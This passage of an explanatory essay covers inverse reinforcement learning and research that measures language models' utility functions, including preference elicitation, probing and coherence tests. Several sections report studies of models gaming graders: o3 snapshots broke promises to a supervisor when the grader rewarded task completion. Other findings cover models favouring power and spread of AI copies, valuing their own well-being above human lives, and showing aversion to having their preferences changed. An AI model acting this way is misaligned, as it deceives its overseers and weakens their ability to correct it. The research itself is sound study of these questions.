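The exponential formula can also be wrong in other ways and still pass the weaker test, as long as the person has some chance of taking every action and takes the best ones most often. Suppose a commuter takes three routes on 60%, 30% and 10% of days, and likes the third more than the second but out of habit rarely takes it. The researcher will correctly identify the first route as the best, but will get the order of the other two wrong, as well as the gaps in utility between the routes. When comparing the person with a machine, the researcher can therefore sometimes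 trust agreement about the best option but not about the options below it. Ng and Russell's assumption of perfectly optimal behaviour fails even the weaker test if it is wrong at all.

The discount factor and the transition probabilities have to be exactly right. In the table of routes, the park is better under both the original reward and the shaped reward when the discount factor is 0.8. At 0.5, the high street is better under the shaped reward, by 4.25 to 2.5. A researcher who assumes the wrong discount factor is therefore choosing from the wrong set of shaped rewards.

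Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that an error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, can make the fitted reward function almost unrelated to the true one. On their scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies identically, the distance between the two can be about 0.5. Slightly misjudging how often the person takes each action can be worse still. In 2023 Skalse and Abate had presumed that a small error in the discount factor would do only a little damage.

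A tiny error can do this if the high street has a potential of 1,000 instead of 10. The two stretches of route B then have rewards of 800 and −997.5, which are still worth 2 in total at a discount factor of 0.8. At 0.79 they are worth about 12, while the park is worth about 4. With a larger potential, an even smaller error would have the same effect.

The theorem covers every conceivable reward function, including implausible ones in which reaching the high street brings a large reward followed by an almost equally large penalty. A researcher who rules out such functions in advance may avoid the worst errors, as Skalse and Abate acknowledge, but must then be sure not to have excluded the true one. Estimates of how fast people discount the future vary widely, and many people don't discount exponentially, so some error in $\gamma$ is practically certain.

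### Assuming something weaker than rationality

One approach is to replace the assumption that people plan well with one that holds for more people. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) considers someone who is still finding out what they like, such as a film watcher who tries musicals and other genres before settling on thrillers. The standard methods would treat the early choices as evidence that this person likes musicals.

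Abdel Sadek and colleagues first assume only that the person's average loss from imperfect choices shrinks to zero over time. A researcher can then learn which option is best simply by guessing that it is whatever the person chose last. But no method is guaranteed to reveal how much better it is. For example, if someone ends up choosing thrillers every night, their choices don't show whether they mildly dislike musicals or can't stand them.

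If the person instead keeps choosing with logit noise while their estimates of the rewards converge on the truth, the researcher can recover the sizes of the rewards. Given a known $\beta$ and a fixed sum for the rewards, the researcher finds the rewards whose predicted choice frequencies match the observed ones. Suppose a newcomer to the town picks routes at random for 20 days and then takes the park 88% of the time. The estimated gap in reward is about 1.67 after 200 days and 1.96 after 2,000 days, close to the true value of 2. The researcher infers the strength of the preference from how often the person still makes mistakes, so it would be harder to measure if the mistakes stopped.

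### Watching in several environments

A better way to resolve the ambiguity from potential shaping is to watch the same person in a different environment. During the roadworks, the original reward predicts that the commuter takes each turning half the time, while the shaped reward predicts the diverted turning almost every time, so a few days of observation would distinguish the two rewards. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves more generally that, in the maximum-entropy model, a reward function can be determined up to a constant from behaviour under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments.

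Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, present a method for choosing the environments in which an expert gives demonstrations. The method first asks for demonstrations in each available environment in turn. Once it has a rough estimate of the reward, it asks for the next demonstration in whichever environment would reveal most about the parts still uncertain. In their experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally good reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the level of noise is known. If the expert departs from the assumed model, the guarantee has an extra error term proportional to how far the expert's behaviour is from optimal.

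The approach suits a robotics laboratory, where researchers can easily change an object's friction but a skilled operator's time is limited. Researchers can't rebuild a town to study a commuter, though roadworks, moves and new jobs sometimes change the commuter's environment. Observing more environments also doesn't rule out the reversed commuter, who wants the opposite and, in every environment, chooses the actions that least satisfy those wants.

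### Asking as well as watching

A researcher could ask the commuter which route they like. In *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues combine demonstrations with human feedback in a single method. Skalse and Abate also suggest adding other sources of data.

People's answers to questions can reveal preferences that their behaviour does not, such as a smoker's wish to stop. But answering a question is also an action, and a sufficiently perverse planner would produce lies. Researchers who use the answers must therefore assume that people speak more sincerely than they act, or at least that their words and actions misrepresent their preferences in different ways. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, though a mild one. They also warn that people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the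 questions.

*Should I State or Should I Show?* found that choices were slightly more predictive than written instructions. That doesn't tell us whether the smoker wants to stop, because the best forecast of tomorrow's smoking is the same either way. It would be more useful to observe whether they pay for a box that locks their cigarettes away, since someone who wants to smoke and plans well has no reason to buy one.

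### Learning how people plan

The most ambitious reply is to build a realistic planner, or learn one from data. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews several attempts. Some researchers have written hyperbolic discounting or attitudes to risk into the planner by hand. Chan and colleagues (2021) tested many such models and found that a wrong planner can produce large errors in the inferred reward, but that a more accurate one produces smaller errors. This is more encouraging than the worst-case theorems. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner and the reward in separate steps, and reported serious practical difficulties.

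*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) focuses on how people look only so far ahead, and look further in some situations than in others. It uses data from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. The model contains several planners that share one reward function but add up rewards over different numbers of steps (2, 3, 5 or 10 in the road-crossing task) and use a learned estimate for later rewards. Another component predicts from the situation how much weight each planner should get.

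They compared this model with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method in which a classifier learns to distinguish the person's steps from those a model generates, and the reward is derived from the classifier. On episodes that neither model had seen, this model correctly predicted 65% of actions for crossing and 72% for overtaking, compared with 55% and 63% for the standard method. The inferred depth of planning also correlated with people's own reports of anxiety and impulsiveness, which suggests that it measures something real about them.

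The reward function was consistent with the one from the standard method, so a better model of how people plan considerably improved the predictions but barely changed what people appeared to want. This agreement does not answer Armstrong and Mindermann's objection, because both methods assume that people are trying to get what they want. That assumption is safe in these tasks, since the participants were playing for a score and most presumably wanted to avoid being run over.

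## Measuring the utility function of a machine

A researcher can read a route planner's objective in its code. A trained system also has a written reward function, but it doesn't settle what the system pursues, because several aims can earn the same high rewards during training.

### Known reward, unknown aim

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an AI agent trained to collect a coin that lay in the same place throughout training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to where the coin had been. Anyone who had predicted the agent's behaviour from its reward function would have been wrong.

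Language models are a less obvious case. During training, an automated process called a grader often scores their outputs. A model that tries to do what its developers intend and a model that tries to satisfy the grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. The researchers took snapshots of OpenAI's model o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training, and made two copies of each snapshot. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained the other on documents in which the grader rewards honesty and the leadership prefers finishing the task. Both copies were then given a coding task in which they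 had to choose between finishing the work and keeping a promise to a supervisor.

An early snapshot broke the promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 24% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late snapshot, the figures were 87% and 9%. Whether the late snapshot kept the promise depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader, even when the leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewards. OpenAI explains in a blog post on the method that the experiment needs two copies because a single copy that followed the grader might have inferred that users wanted the same thing.

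Even this doesn't give us the late snapshot's utility function. The snapshot might pursue the grader's approval for its own sake or to avoid being modified, and the measurement by Højmark and colleagues doesn't distinguish the two.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a milder mismatch that reached the public. It traces ChatGPT's increasingly frequent mentions of goblins and gremlins to a reward that developers had designed for an optional "Nerdy" personality. The reward applied only to answers in that personality, but during training the mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in other answers.

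Researchers have to infer a trained model's preferences from its choices, as they do with people, but they can ask a model far more questions than any person would answer.

### Five hundred outcomes, twenty answers per pair

Mazeika and colleagues measured the preferences of 23 language models, 18 of them open-source. The best known were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2, which newer models have since overtaken. The team wrote 500 outcomes as short statements about the world, such as the model receiving a kayak, the model becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, an asteroid devastating the Earth, and Japan granting citizenship to some AIs.

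Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about. The procedure starts by comparing each outcome with two others chosen at random, and fits rough utilities to the answers. It then selects further pairs in batches of 500 and refits after each batch. It favours pairs whose outcomes have not yet come up often and whose utilities look close, because comparing outcomes with very different utilities adds little information. It ends with 8,965 pairs. The model answers each question 20 times, ten with the outcomes in each order, giving about 180,000 answers.

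The next step is to fit the Thurstone version of the random utility model, which means finding 1,000 numbers, a mean and a variance for each outcome. To see what it does with one pair, suppose a model picks the kayak over a pet parrot in 16 of 20 answers. The sum is easy by hand if both variances equal 1, which is what *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) assumes for every outcome in a similar experiment. Then

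$$0.80 = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{kayak}}-\mu_{\text{parrot}}}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

A standard normal variable falls below 0.84 with probability 0.80, so the kayak's mean is $0.84 \times \sqrt{2} = 1.19$ standard deviations above the parrot's. If the model had picked the kayak 18 times out of 20, the gap would have been 1.81, and if it had picked it all 20 times, no finite gap would have been large enough.

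One pair gives only a rough estimate of the gap. A model that chooses the kayak in 16 of 20 answers could easily have a true rate anywhere from 58% to 92%, which means a gap of 0.3 to 2.0. The other pairs make the fit more precise, because each outcome appears in about 36 of them.

The order in which two options appear can change a model's choice. When GPT-4o has to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picks whichever comes first. If the sum rises to $10,000, it picks the money in both orders, and if the sum falls to $1,000, it picks the car in both. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the model expresses indifference by always answering "A" when it has to pick a letter. Pooling the two orders turns such answers into an even split, and across many models this helps the fitted utilities predict new answers. But the same improvement would appear if a bias towards one position overrode weak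 preferences.

### How well the utilities fit

To test the fit, Mazeika and colleagues set aside randomly chosen pairs of outcomes and checked how often the model's majority choice had the higher fitted utility. For comparison, they fitted utilities to a program that answers at random.

| | Random answers | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs predicted correctly | 50.3% | 92.0% |
| Average share of answers for the more popular option | 58.7% | 90.3% |
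| Chance that three outcomes form a cycle | 33% | 2.5% |

(Random answers score above 50% in the second row because 20 coin tosses seldom split exactly ten to ten.)

All three measures improved with capability, which Mazeika and colleagues judged by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They report that cycles fell below 1% in the largest models, although GPT-4o's figure, converted from the logarithm they give, is about 2.5%. GPT-4o's utilities also stayed much the same when the questions were in other languages, had typos or different option labels, or followed long stretches of code.

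A score of 92% is far above chance, but it is partly due to what is on the list. A random pair often contains a gift and a catastrophe, and almost any sensible ranking predicts the choice between them.

The utilities come mostly from choices between simple outcomes, so they may not apply to gambles. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also fitted utilities to lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, and compared each with the expected utility of its prizes. The discrepancy was smaller in more capable models (its correlation with exam scores was −0.87). This was also true, though less reliably (−0.68), when the question gave no probabilities and the model had to supply its own. For example, a model's utility for a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of its utilities for victories by the individual candidates, weighted by their chances.

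Another test concerned outcomes that are good mainly for what they lead to. In one of 20 small scenarios, Bob has a 70% chance of promotion if he works hard and a 20% chance if he doesn't, and otherwise he burns out. If promotion has a utility of 1 and burning out has a utility of 0, working hard should have a utility of 0.7 and not working hard a utility of 0.2. The utilities of more capable models came closer to this pattern. When Mazeika and colleagues substituted implausible probabilities, so that hard work made promotion less likely, the models' utilities fitted the pattern much less well.

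Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers infer that models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, give a reason to doubt this. They repeated the measurement on seven newer models, using policies and lives saved as the outcomes, and the utilities predicted 94.4% of new choices. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. The model had ranked this outcome high in some cases and low in others. Language-model judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the entry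 written for the high-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Entries written after an appeal to make an effort won 76.8% of their comparisons, so the quality of the writing could change. The fitted utilities thus predicted which of two outcomes a model would pick, but not how well it would write when that outcome was at stake.

### Utilities in the activations

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers, with the weights chosen so that the sum predicts some other quantity. Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to predict an outcome's mean utility and variance from the activations produced when the model processed that outcome alone. In a Llama model with one billion parameters, the probe did little better than chance. In one with 70 billion, it predicted choices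 almost as well as the utilities fitted directly to the model's answers.

A probe can predict a model's utilities without detecting anything like a preference. If a model dislikes harmful tasks, for example, a probe that only detects harm will predict its utilities rather well. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) took several precautions against this in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They fitted utilities to two models' choices between tasks and trained probes on the models' activations to predict them. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 in Qwen-3.5-122B, better than predictions from a separate system that encodes only what a text is about. They then told Gemma to play an evil character. The probe had rated harmless tasks above harmful ones, but it now rated the harmful ones higher, while the separate system's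 ratings did not reverse.

Gilg and colleagues had Gemma choose between two tasks while they added the probe's scaled weights to its activations for one task and subtracted them from its activations for the other. Depending on the direction of the change, Gemma picked a given task about 1% or about 99% of the time. Random weights of the same size had no effect. This is much better evidence that an internal quantity drives choice than any fit to answers could be. But the quantity depends on the character the model is playing, so a probe measures that character's preferences.

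*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg, 2026) suggests that the link between such quantities and choice comes from training on preferences. Berg attached an activation pattern associated with good or bad states to one of two meaningless "zones", removed the pattern, and let the model choose a zone. The pattern still influenced the choice, in proportion to its strength. The effect was almost absent in a model trained only to predict text, and emerged when developers trained that model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

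### What the models preferred

Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar utilities. They compared models by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of utilities, treated as vectors, point in the same direction, regardless of the scale of each list. They suspect that the models converge because they learn from much the same text. Some convergence would appear even without shared text, because a small model that often answers at random has noisy utilities, which makes it less similar to every other model.

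Comparing models with each other, or a model with a person, is also difficult because the questions don't specify what the world is already like. Mazeika and colleagues point out that a model that believes cancer has already been cured may assign little utility to the news of a cure, and would then seem to care less about cancer than it does.

The most striking results are exchange rates between lives. To obtain them, Mazeika and colleagues asked about different quantities of each good and fitted a curve,

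$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X,$$

where $N$ is the number of units of good $X$. Suppose that $a$ is 1 for both Japanese and American lives, and that $b$ is higher by 2.3 for Japanese lives. One Japanese life then has the same utility as ten American lives, because $\ln 10 = 2.3$. GPT-4o's answers implied roughly this rate. They also implied about ten Christian lives for the life of one atheist, and a higher value on the model's own well-being than on that of a middle-class American. Asked outright, the same model may deny that it ranks people by country.

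These rates depend as much on how the model responds to numbers as on how it ranks countries. When the two slopes both equal $a$, the rate is $e^{(b_X-b_Y)/a}$. With a gap of 2.3 between $b_X$ and $b_Y$, reducing $a$ from 1 to 0.5 would raise the rate from 10 to 1 to 100 to 1. A model whose utility barely changed with the number of people would produce enormous exchange rates from a mild preference between countries. Mazeika and colleagues discard goods for which the curve fits badly, but a nearly flat curve can fit very well.

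Mazeika and colleagues measured discounting by having the models choose between $1,000 now and various sums after delays of one month to five years. GPT-4o's answers fit a hyperbolic discount curve closely and an exponential one poorly, and the hyperbolic fit improved as models became more capable. The researchers infer that these models place considerable weight on the future, but that doesn't follow from the curve's shape alone. A hyperbolic curve levels off at long delays, but a hyperbolic discounter with a large $k$ can still care very little about next year.

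Researchers rated each outcome by how much power it would give an AI and correlated the ratings with the models' utilities. Most models moderately favoured non-coercive power, regardless of capability, while the more capable models mostly disfavoured coercive power. The models' utilities also correlated moderately and positively with how much an outcome would spread copies of the AI or similar AIs, with correlations above 0.5 for some models.

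Corrigibility here means willingness to accept changes to one's own preferences. Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which the model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and examined how the model ranked them. More capable models were more averse to reversing strong preferences than to reversing weak ones. We should expect some of this aversion from any agent with a utility function, since a future self with reversed preferences would tend to bring about outcomes that the present self dislikes. The finding concerns only how models rank described futures, and Mazeika and colleagues say that it does not show models actively resisting changes to their values.

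### Simulated politicians and simulated citizens

Mazeika and colleagues also compared models with simulated politicians. They elicited utilities for 150 American policy proposals and had a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, answer as Joe Biden, Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and other politicians, using prompts such as "You are Joe Biden." They then placed the models and the simulated politicians on a map. One dimension, running from left to right, accounted for 74% of the variation, and the models clustered together on the left. The map therefore shows how far the models' own answers are from Llama's simulations of politicians. Those simulations may be quite accurate for famous people with long public records, but nobody checked them against the politicians' own answers.

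The same is true of the "citizen assembly" used as a target for retraining. For each question, Mazeika and colleagues drew six profiles from US census data, randomly assigned each a political party, and had Llama-3.3-70B vote as each person. They then trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to reproduce the votes. Its agreement with the simulated majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and the model moved away from the cluster on the political map.

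This is good evidence that developers can change a model's utilities in a chosen direction, but it is no evidence that the new utilities are closer to those of Americans. The prompt told the simulated Democrats not to assume far-left views and the simulated Republicans not to assume moderate ones, which may well have shifted the target to the political right. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge using stand-ins and call these experiments a proof of concept.

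### Reading the output scores

Researchers can't distinguish a strong preference from an overwhelming one with twenty answers. In the logit model, a utility gap of 5 makes a model pick the better option 99.3% of the time and a gap of 10 makes it 99.995%, so in both cases the model will most likely pick the better option all 20 times. Buchanan and Foster avoid this problem in models with accessible internals by reading the scores that the models use to generate their answers.

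To see why softmax, the rule that turns these scores into probabilities, is exactly a logit model, suppose an agent adds noise $\tau\varepsilon_i$ to the score $u_i$ of each token, where $\varepsilon_i$ has a standard Gumbel distribution, and picks the token with the highest total. Buchanan and Foster work out the probability of each choice by integration, but a race between alarms gives the same answer. If $\varepsilon$ is a Gumbel variable, $e^{-\varepsilon}$ has the distribution of the waiting time for an alarm that goes off at random, on average once a minute. The highest total $u_i + \tau\varepsilon_i$ belongs to the token with the smallest value of

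$$e^{-u_i/\tau}\, e^{-\varepsilon_i},$$

which is the waiting time for an alarm with a rate of $e^{u_i/\tau}$ per minute. When several such alarms run at once, the chance that a given one goes off first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. So the agent picks token $i$ with probability $e^{u_i/\tau} / \sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}$, and this is the softmax rule.

Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each with a stated expected return and standard deviation (a measure of how much the return varies). Each model had to reply with one letter. The researchers read the scores directly for seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. They relied mainly on repeated answers for the other five, which came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

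They presented each pair in both orders and took half the difference between the two score gaps:

$$\Delta z = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta u - \Delta u^{\text{mirror}}\right),$$

where both gaps are the score for "A" minus the score for "B". Suppose that coming first adds 5 to an option's score and that the better portfolio is worth 1 more than the other. The gap is 6 when the better portfolio comes first and 4 when it comes second, so the formula returns 1, the correct preference. Pooling the replies, as Mazeika and colleagues do, gives a different result. The model picks the better portfolio 99.8% of the time in one order and 1.8% in the other, an average of 51%, which looks like indifference. GPT-4o's answers about the car and the $3,000 could hide a preference of this kind.

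### Six tests of consistency

Before estimating any utilities, Buchanan and Foster tested whether the choices were consistent enough for a utility function to describe them. Each test gives a score from 0 to 1.

| Test | Requirement | Range over 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | All the probability goes to the letters on offer | 0.758–1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios are equally likely | 0.000–0.836 |
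| Monotonicity | A portfolio with a higher return and less risk is the likelier choice | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | If A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C | 0.857–1.000 |
| Continuity | As a portfolio improves from worse than B to better than B, the model passes through indifference | 1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a clearly worse third portfolio leaves the odds between the first two unchanged | 0.122–0.920 |

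The models did very well when the portfolios clearly differed, but badly when only the presentation differed. Qwen 3 (14B) scored 0.001 on reflexivity, meaning it gave more than 99.9% of the probability to one of two identical portfolios. This costs an investor nothing when the portfolios are identical, but it matters more when they are different and about equally good. Among the open-weight models, position alone decided none of the choices in which one portfolio was clearly better, 14% of those that traded return against risk, and 42% of those between portfolios with equal estimated utility.

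Failures of independence are harder to dismiss. Under the softmax rule, the odds of A against B within a single prompt depend only on their two scores. But adding a third portfolio changes the prompt, and the model recomputes every score. The lowest independence score, 0.122, corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 15, and the highest, 0.920, to a factor of 1.17. The ranking of the first two portfolios often stays the same, but the size of the utility gap between them changes, so a gap measured on one menu may not apply to another.

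### Risk aversion, measured and installed

To estimate attitudes to risk, Buchanan and Foster assume that the utility of a portfolio with expected return $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, both in per cent, is

$$V = \mu - \beta(\sigma^2 + \mu^2).$$

All twelve models had a positive $\beta$, which means they were risk-averse, with values from about 0.003 for the two Qwen models to 0.011 for Ministral 3. The difference is large enough to change decisions. For example, suppose one portfolio returns 10% with a standard deviation of 30%, and a safer one returns 6% with a standard deviation of 15%. The riskier portfolio has the higher expected utility when $\beta = 0.003$ (7.0 against 5.2), but the safer one does when $\beta = 0.011$ (3.1 against −1.0).

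The estimates are much less stable than their small standard errors suggest. When Buchanan and Foster put the same portfolios into a compact table, Ministral's $\beta$ fell from 0.011 to 0.004, in the middle of the range for the other models. Llama 3.1 (8B)'s fell from 0.009 to 0.00015, which is barely distinguishable from indifference to risk. Rewording the question changed one model's risk aversion by a factor of 60, while the twelve models differed by a factor of less than four under the original wording. The models tend to be risk-averse in this task, but a ranking of them by risk aversion would apply only to the wording used.

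When Buchanan and Foster let four models reason before answering, position bias increased in all four and changed direction in one. Estimated risk aversion fell in two of the models and rose in the other two.

With a machine, unlike a person, researchers can also install a known utility function and check whether the method recovers it. Buchanan and Foster trained two copies of Llama 3.1 (8B) so that their score gaps matched the formula for $V$, with $\beta$ set to 0.0001 in one and 0.0045 in the other. On portfolio pairs that the copies had not seen in training, the estimates of $\beta$ were 0.000087 and 0.00456. These miss the targets by about 4 and 3.5 of the paper's own standard errors, so the targets lie outside the 95% confidence intervals, although Buchanan and Foster report that they lie inside. The differences are too small to matter to an investor.

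The method therefore works when the formula is true, and a developer can give a model a chosen attitude to risk, at least for choices between two portfolios in this format. Training also penalised bias between identical portfolios and nearly removed it. It penalised changes in the odds when a worse third portfolio appeared too, but the more risk-averse copy was still less consistent than the original model on independence, scoring 0.800 against 0.920.

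## Checking whether one utility function describes the machine

The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to GPT-4o predicted 92% of its choices between new pairs of outcomes, but GPT-4o had already compared each outcome in those pairs with dozens of others. A model could score just as well and still prefer a library that opens three days a week to a playground, and the playground to a library that opens four days a week. The test would not detect this if the four-day library wasn't on the list of outcomes.

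Fitted utilities with a good score may still average several different rankings, as they would for the town where half the residents want a park and half want a clinic. They may also predict which letter a model picks but nothing else it does.

### Making an outcome slightly better

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write six variations on each, three worse than the original and three better. They call the resulting seven steps a ladder. They left out outcomes that vary only in quantity, such as sums of money, and outcomes that either happen or don't, such as the abolition of the Electoral College. GPT-5.5 then checked the ladders by comparing the steps in pairs, putting all seven in order, and looking for steps that changed more than the intended property, and 100 of the 146 ladders passed.

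The tested models compared every step of every ladder with the same 30 statements, ten times in each order. For one ladder and one statement, this gives seven win rates. If the model's preferences are coherent, a better step should never win less often against the same statement:

$$p_1 \le p_2 \le \dots \le p_7.$$

Each model produces 3,000 such curves, and its score is the share that never fall.

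| Model | Better of two steps chosen, without reasoning | Curves that never fall, without reasoning | Curves that never fall, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 95.8% | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 98.4% | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.0% | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 97.7% | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 98.6% | 79.5% | 70.7% |

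GPT-5.4 almost always picks the better of two steps in a direct comparison, yet most of its curves fall at some point. It may pick step 5 over step 4, step 4 over a statement about the economy, and that statement over step 5, which is a cycle that no utility function can represent.

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than size. Reasoning helped all three GPT models considerably, but it lowered GLM-4.5's score by nearly nine points. Size is not a reliable guide either, since Llama 3.1, with eight billion parameters and no reasoning, scored 60.0%, slightly above GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Mazeika and colleagues had found that more capable models were more coherent. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because random pairs of outcomes are usually easy to rank, while neighbouring steps on a ladder are close together, and cycles are most likely among close options.

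The measure is very strict. Suppose an agent fits a random utility model perfectly, and its true win rates on one ladder are 10, 20, 35, 50, 65, 75 and 90%. If it answers each question 20 times, with independent noise, there is about a 60% chance that the observed curve will drop at some point. By this measure, a perfectly coherent but noisy agent would do no better on that ladder than GPT-5.4 does on average.

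Chance explains few of GPT-5.4's failures, however, because the experiment used a temperature of 0, at which a model gives nearly the same answer every time, and the win rates were mostly close to 0 or 1. But a temperature of 0 can also make a small difference, such as a slight effect of wording, look like a complete reversal. If a step beats a statement by 0.1 on the logit scale and the next step loses to it by 0.1, the win rates would be 52% and 48% at a temperature of 1, but 100% and 0% at a temperature of 0.

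The measure is lenient in that flat curves pass. A model that always answered "A" would have a win rate of 50% at every step and a perfect score. With reasoning, 80.1% of Opus 4.6's curves never fall, but only 58.0% show a statistically reliable rise, so at least 22% pass without one. Many of these may be harmless cases where the statement is much better or much worse than everything on the ladder, but they are little evidence of coherence. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied 24 language models and object more generally that forced choices mix real preferences with artefacts of the questioning method.

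The models look better on less strict measures. Ajayi and colleagues fitted a regression that uses the step and the statement to predict whether a model will choose the ladder or the statement. Given one answer of each kind from new data, the regression correctly told them apart about 92% of the time, compared with 66% when the steps were shuffled. So the models respond to improvements in an outcome, but not reliably enough to keep close options in order. When comparing a model with a person, a researcher should put little weight on small gaps in the model's utilities.

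Flaws in the ladders may have caused some of the failures. GPT-5.5 checked the original 146 ladders for unintended changes, but the results were inconclusive for 115, and Ajayi and colleagues did not drop any ladder for that reason. They also report that models did worst on religion and personal freedom, and suggest that the models are reproducing real disagreements in their training text. This is plausible, but only one ladder was about religion and three were about personal freedom, so a few awkward sentences could have produced the same result.

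### One ranking or several

Suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time. If its choices come from a single utility function with equal noise on every option, it must pick A over C at least 70% of the time, because the utility gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C. This condition is called strong stochastic transitivity.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested the condition on seven open-weight models. They used four sets of 50 items and asked which of two jokes was funnier, which US city had more people, which isotope had the longer half-life, and which of two people a driverless car should sacrifice. The last set comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected such judgements from the public. In nearly every case the models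 broke the condition by more than a single noisy ranking would. This was still true when they analysed each combination of prompt wording and presentation order separately.

With this many answers, even a trivial departure from the condition is statistically significant. On city populations, Qwen 3.6 35B fell short of it by an average of only 0.02 percentage points more than noise would explain. For OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine, the average excess was 9 points.

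The test also rules out less than Chawla and colleagues say. They state that every random utility model satisfies the condition, but the version that Mazeika and colleagues fitted gives each outcome its own variance and can break it. For example, if A, B and C have means of 1, 0 and −0.1 and variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 9, the model picks A over B 84% of the time and B over C 51% of the time, but A over C only 64% of the time. Unequal variances can't produce a full cycle, though, because the option with the higher mean is always picked more than half the time. GPT-OSS 20B did produce a full cycle, in which it would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, the executive before an old woman, and the old woman before the athlete.

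A mixture of rankings can produce cycles even if each ranking is consistent. Suppose a model uses each of these rankings a third of the time: A, B, C; then B, C, A; then C, A, B. It picks A over B 67% of the time, B over C 67% of the time, and C over A 67% of the time. A single utility function fitted to these answers would give all three options the same utility. Voting theorists have known since the Middle Ages that groups of voters can produce such cycles.

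Chawla and colleagues therefore fitted up to five rankings to each model's answers. In their formula, the model uses ranking $k$ with probability $\pi_k$. It then either tosses a coin, with probability $\alpha_k$, or follows the logit rule with that ranking's utilities $\theta_k$:

$$P(i \succ j) = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + \frac{1-\alpha_k}{1+e^{-(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})}}\right].$$

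In most cases, the mixture predicted choices on pairs left out of the fitting at least as well as a single ranking did. The table gives the effective number of rankings, which equals the actual number if the model uses them all equally often and is lower if one dominates.

| | Moral Machine | City populations |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.18 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.11 |
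| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 (poor fit) | 3.03 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 4.86 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| People | 2.57 | – |

The right-hand column shows why the left should be interpreted with caution. City populations are matters of fact, yet describing OLMo 3's answers about them took almost five rankings. DeepSeek-R1 ranked Denver, the nineteenth-largest US city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. A model may thus have several rankings because of confusion about particular items, which could also explain some of its moral rankings.

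Some of the rankings may also come from differences between the prompts. Half of the wordings assigned the model a role, such as a professional comedian, and the mixture was fitted to all the wordings together. Gilg and colleagues found that an assigned character can reverse a model's preferences. The separate tests of each wording show that differences between prompts don't explain all the inconsistency, but not how many rankings would remain under a single prompt.

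On the Moral Machine, three rankings describe the human answers, with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%. The first puts saving children and pregnant women above saving executives and criminals. The second is roughly the opposite and gives priority to doctors, executives and people who obey the crossing signal. A single ranking describes Gemma 4 31B's answers. It resembles the first human ranking (a rank correlation of 0.68) and is unrelated to the third.

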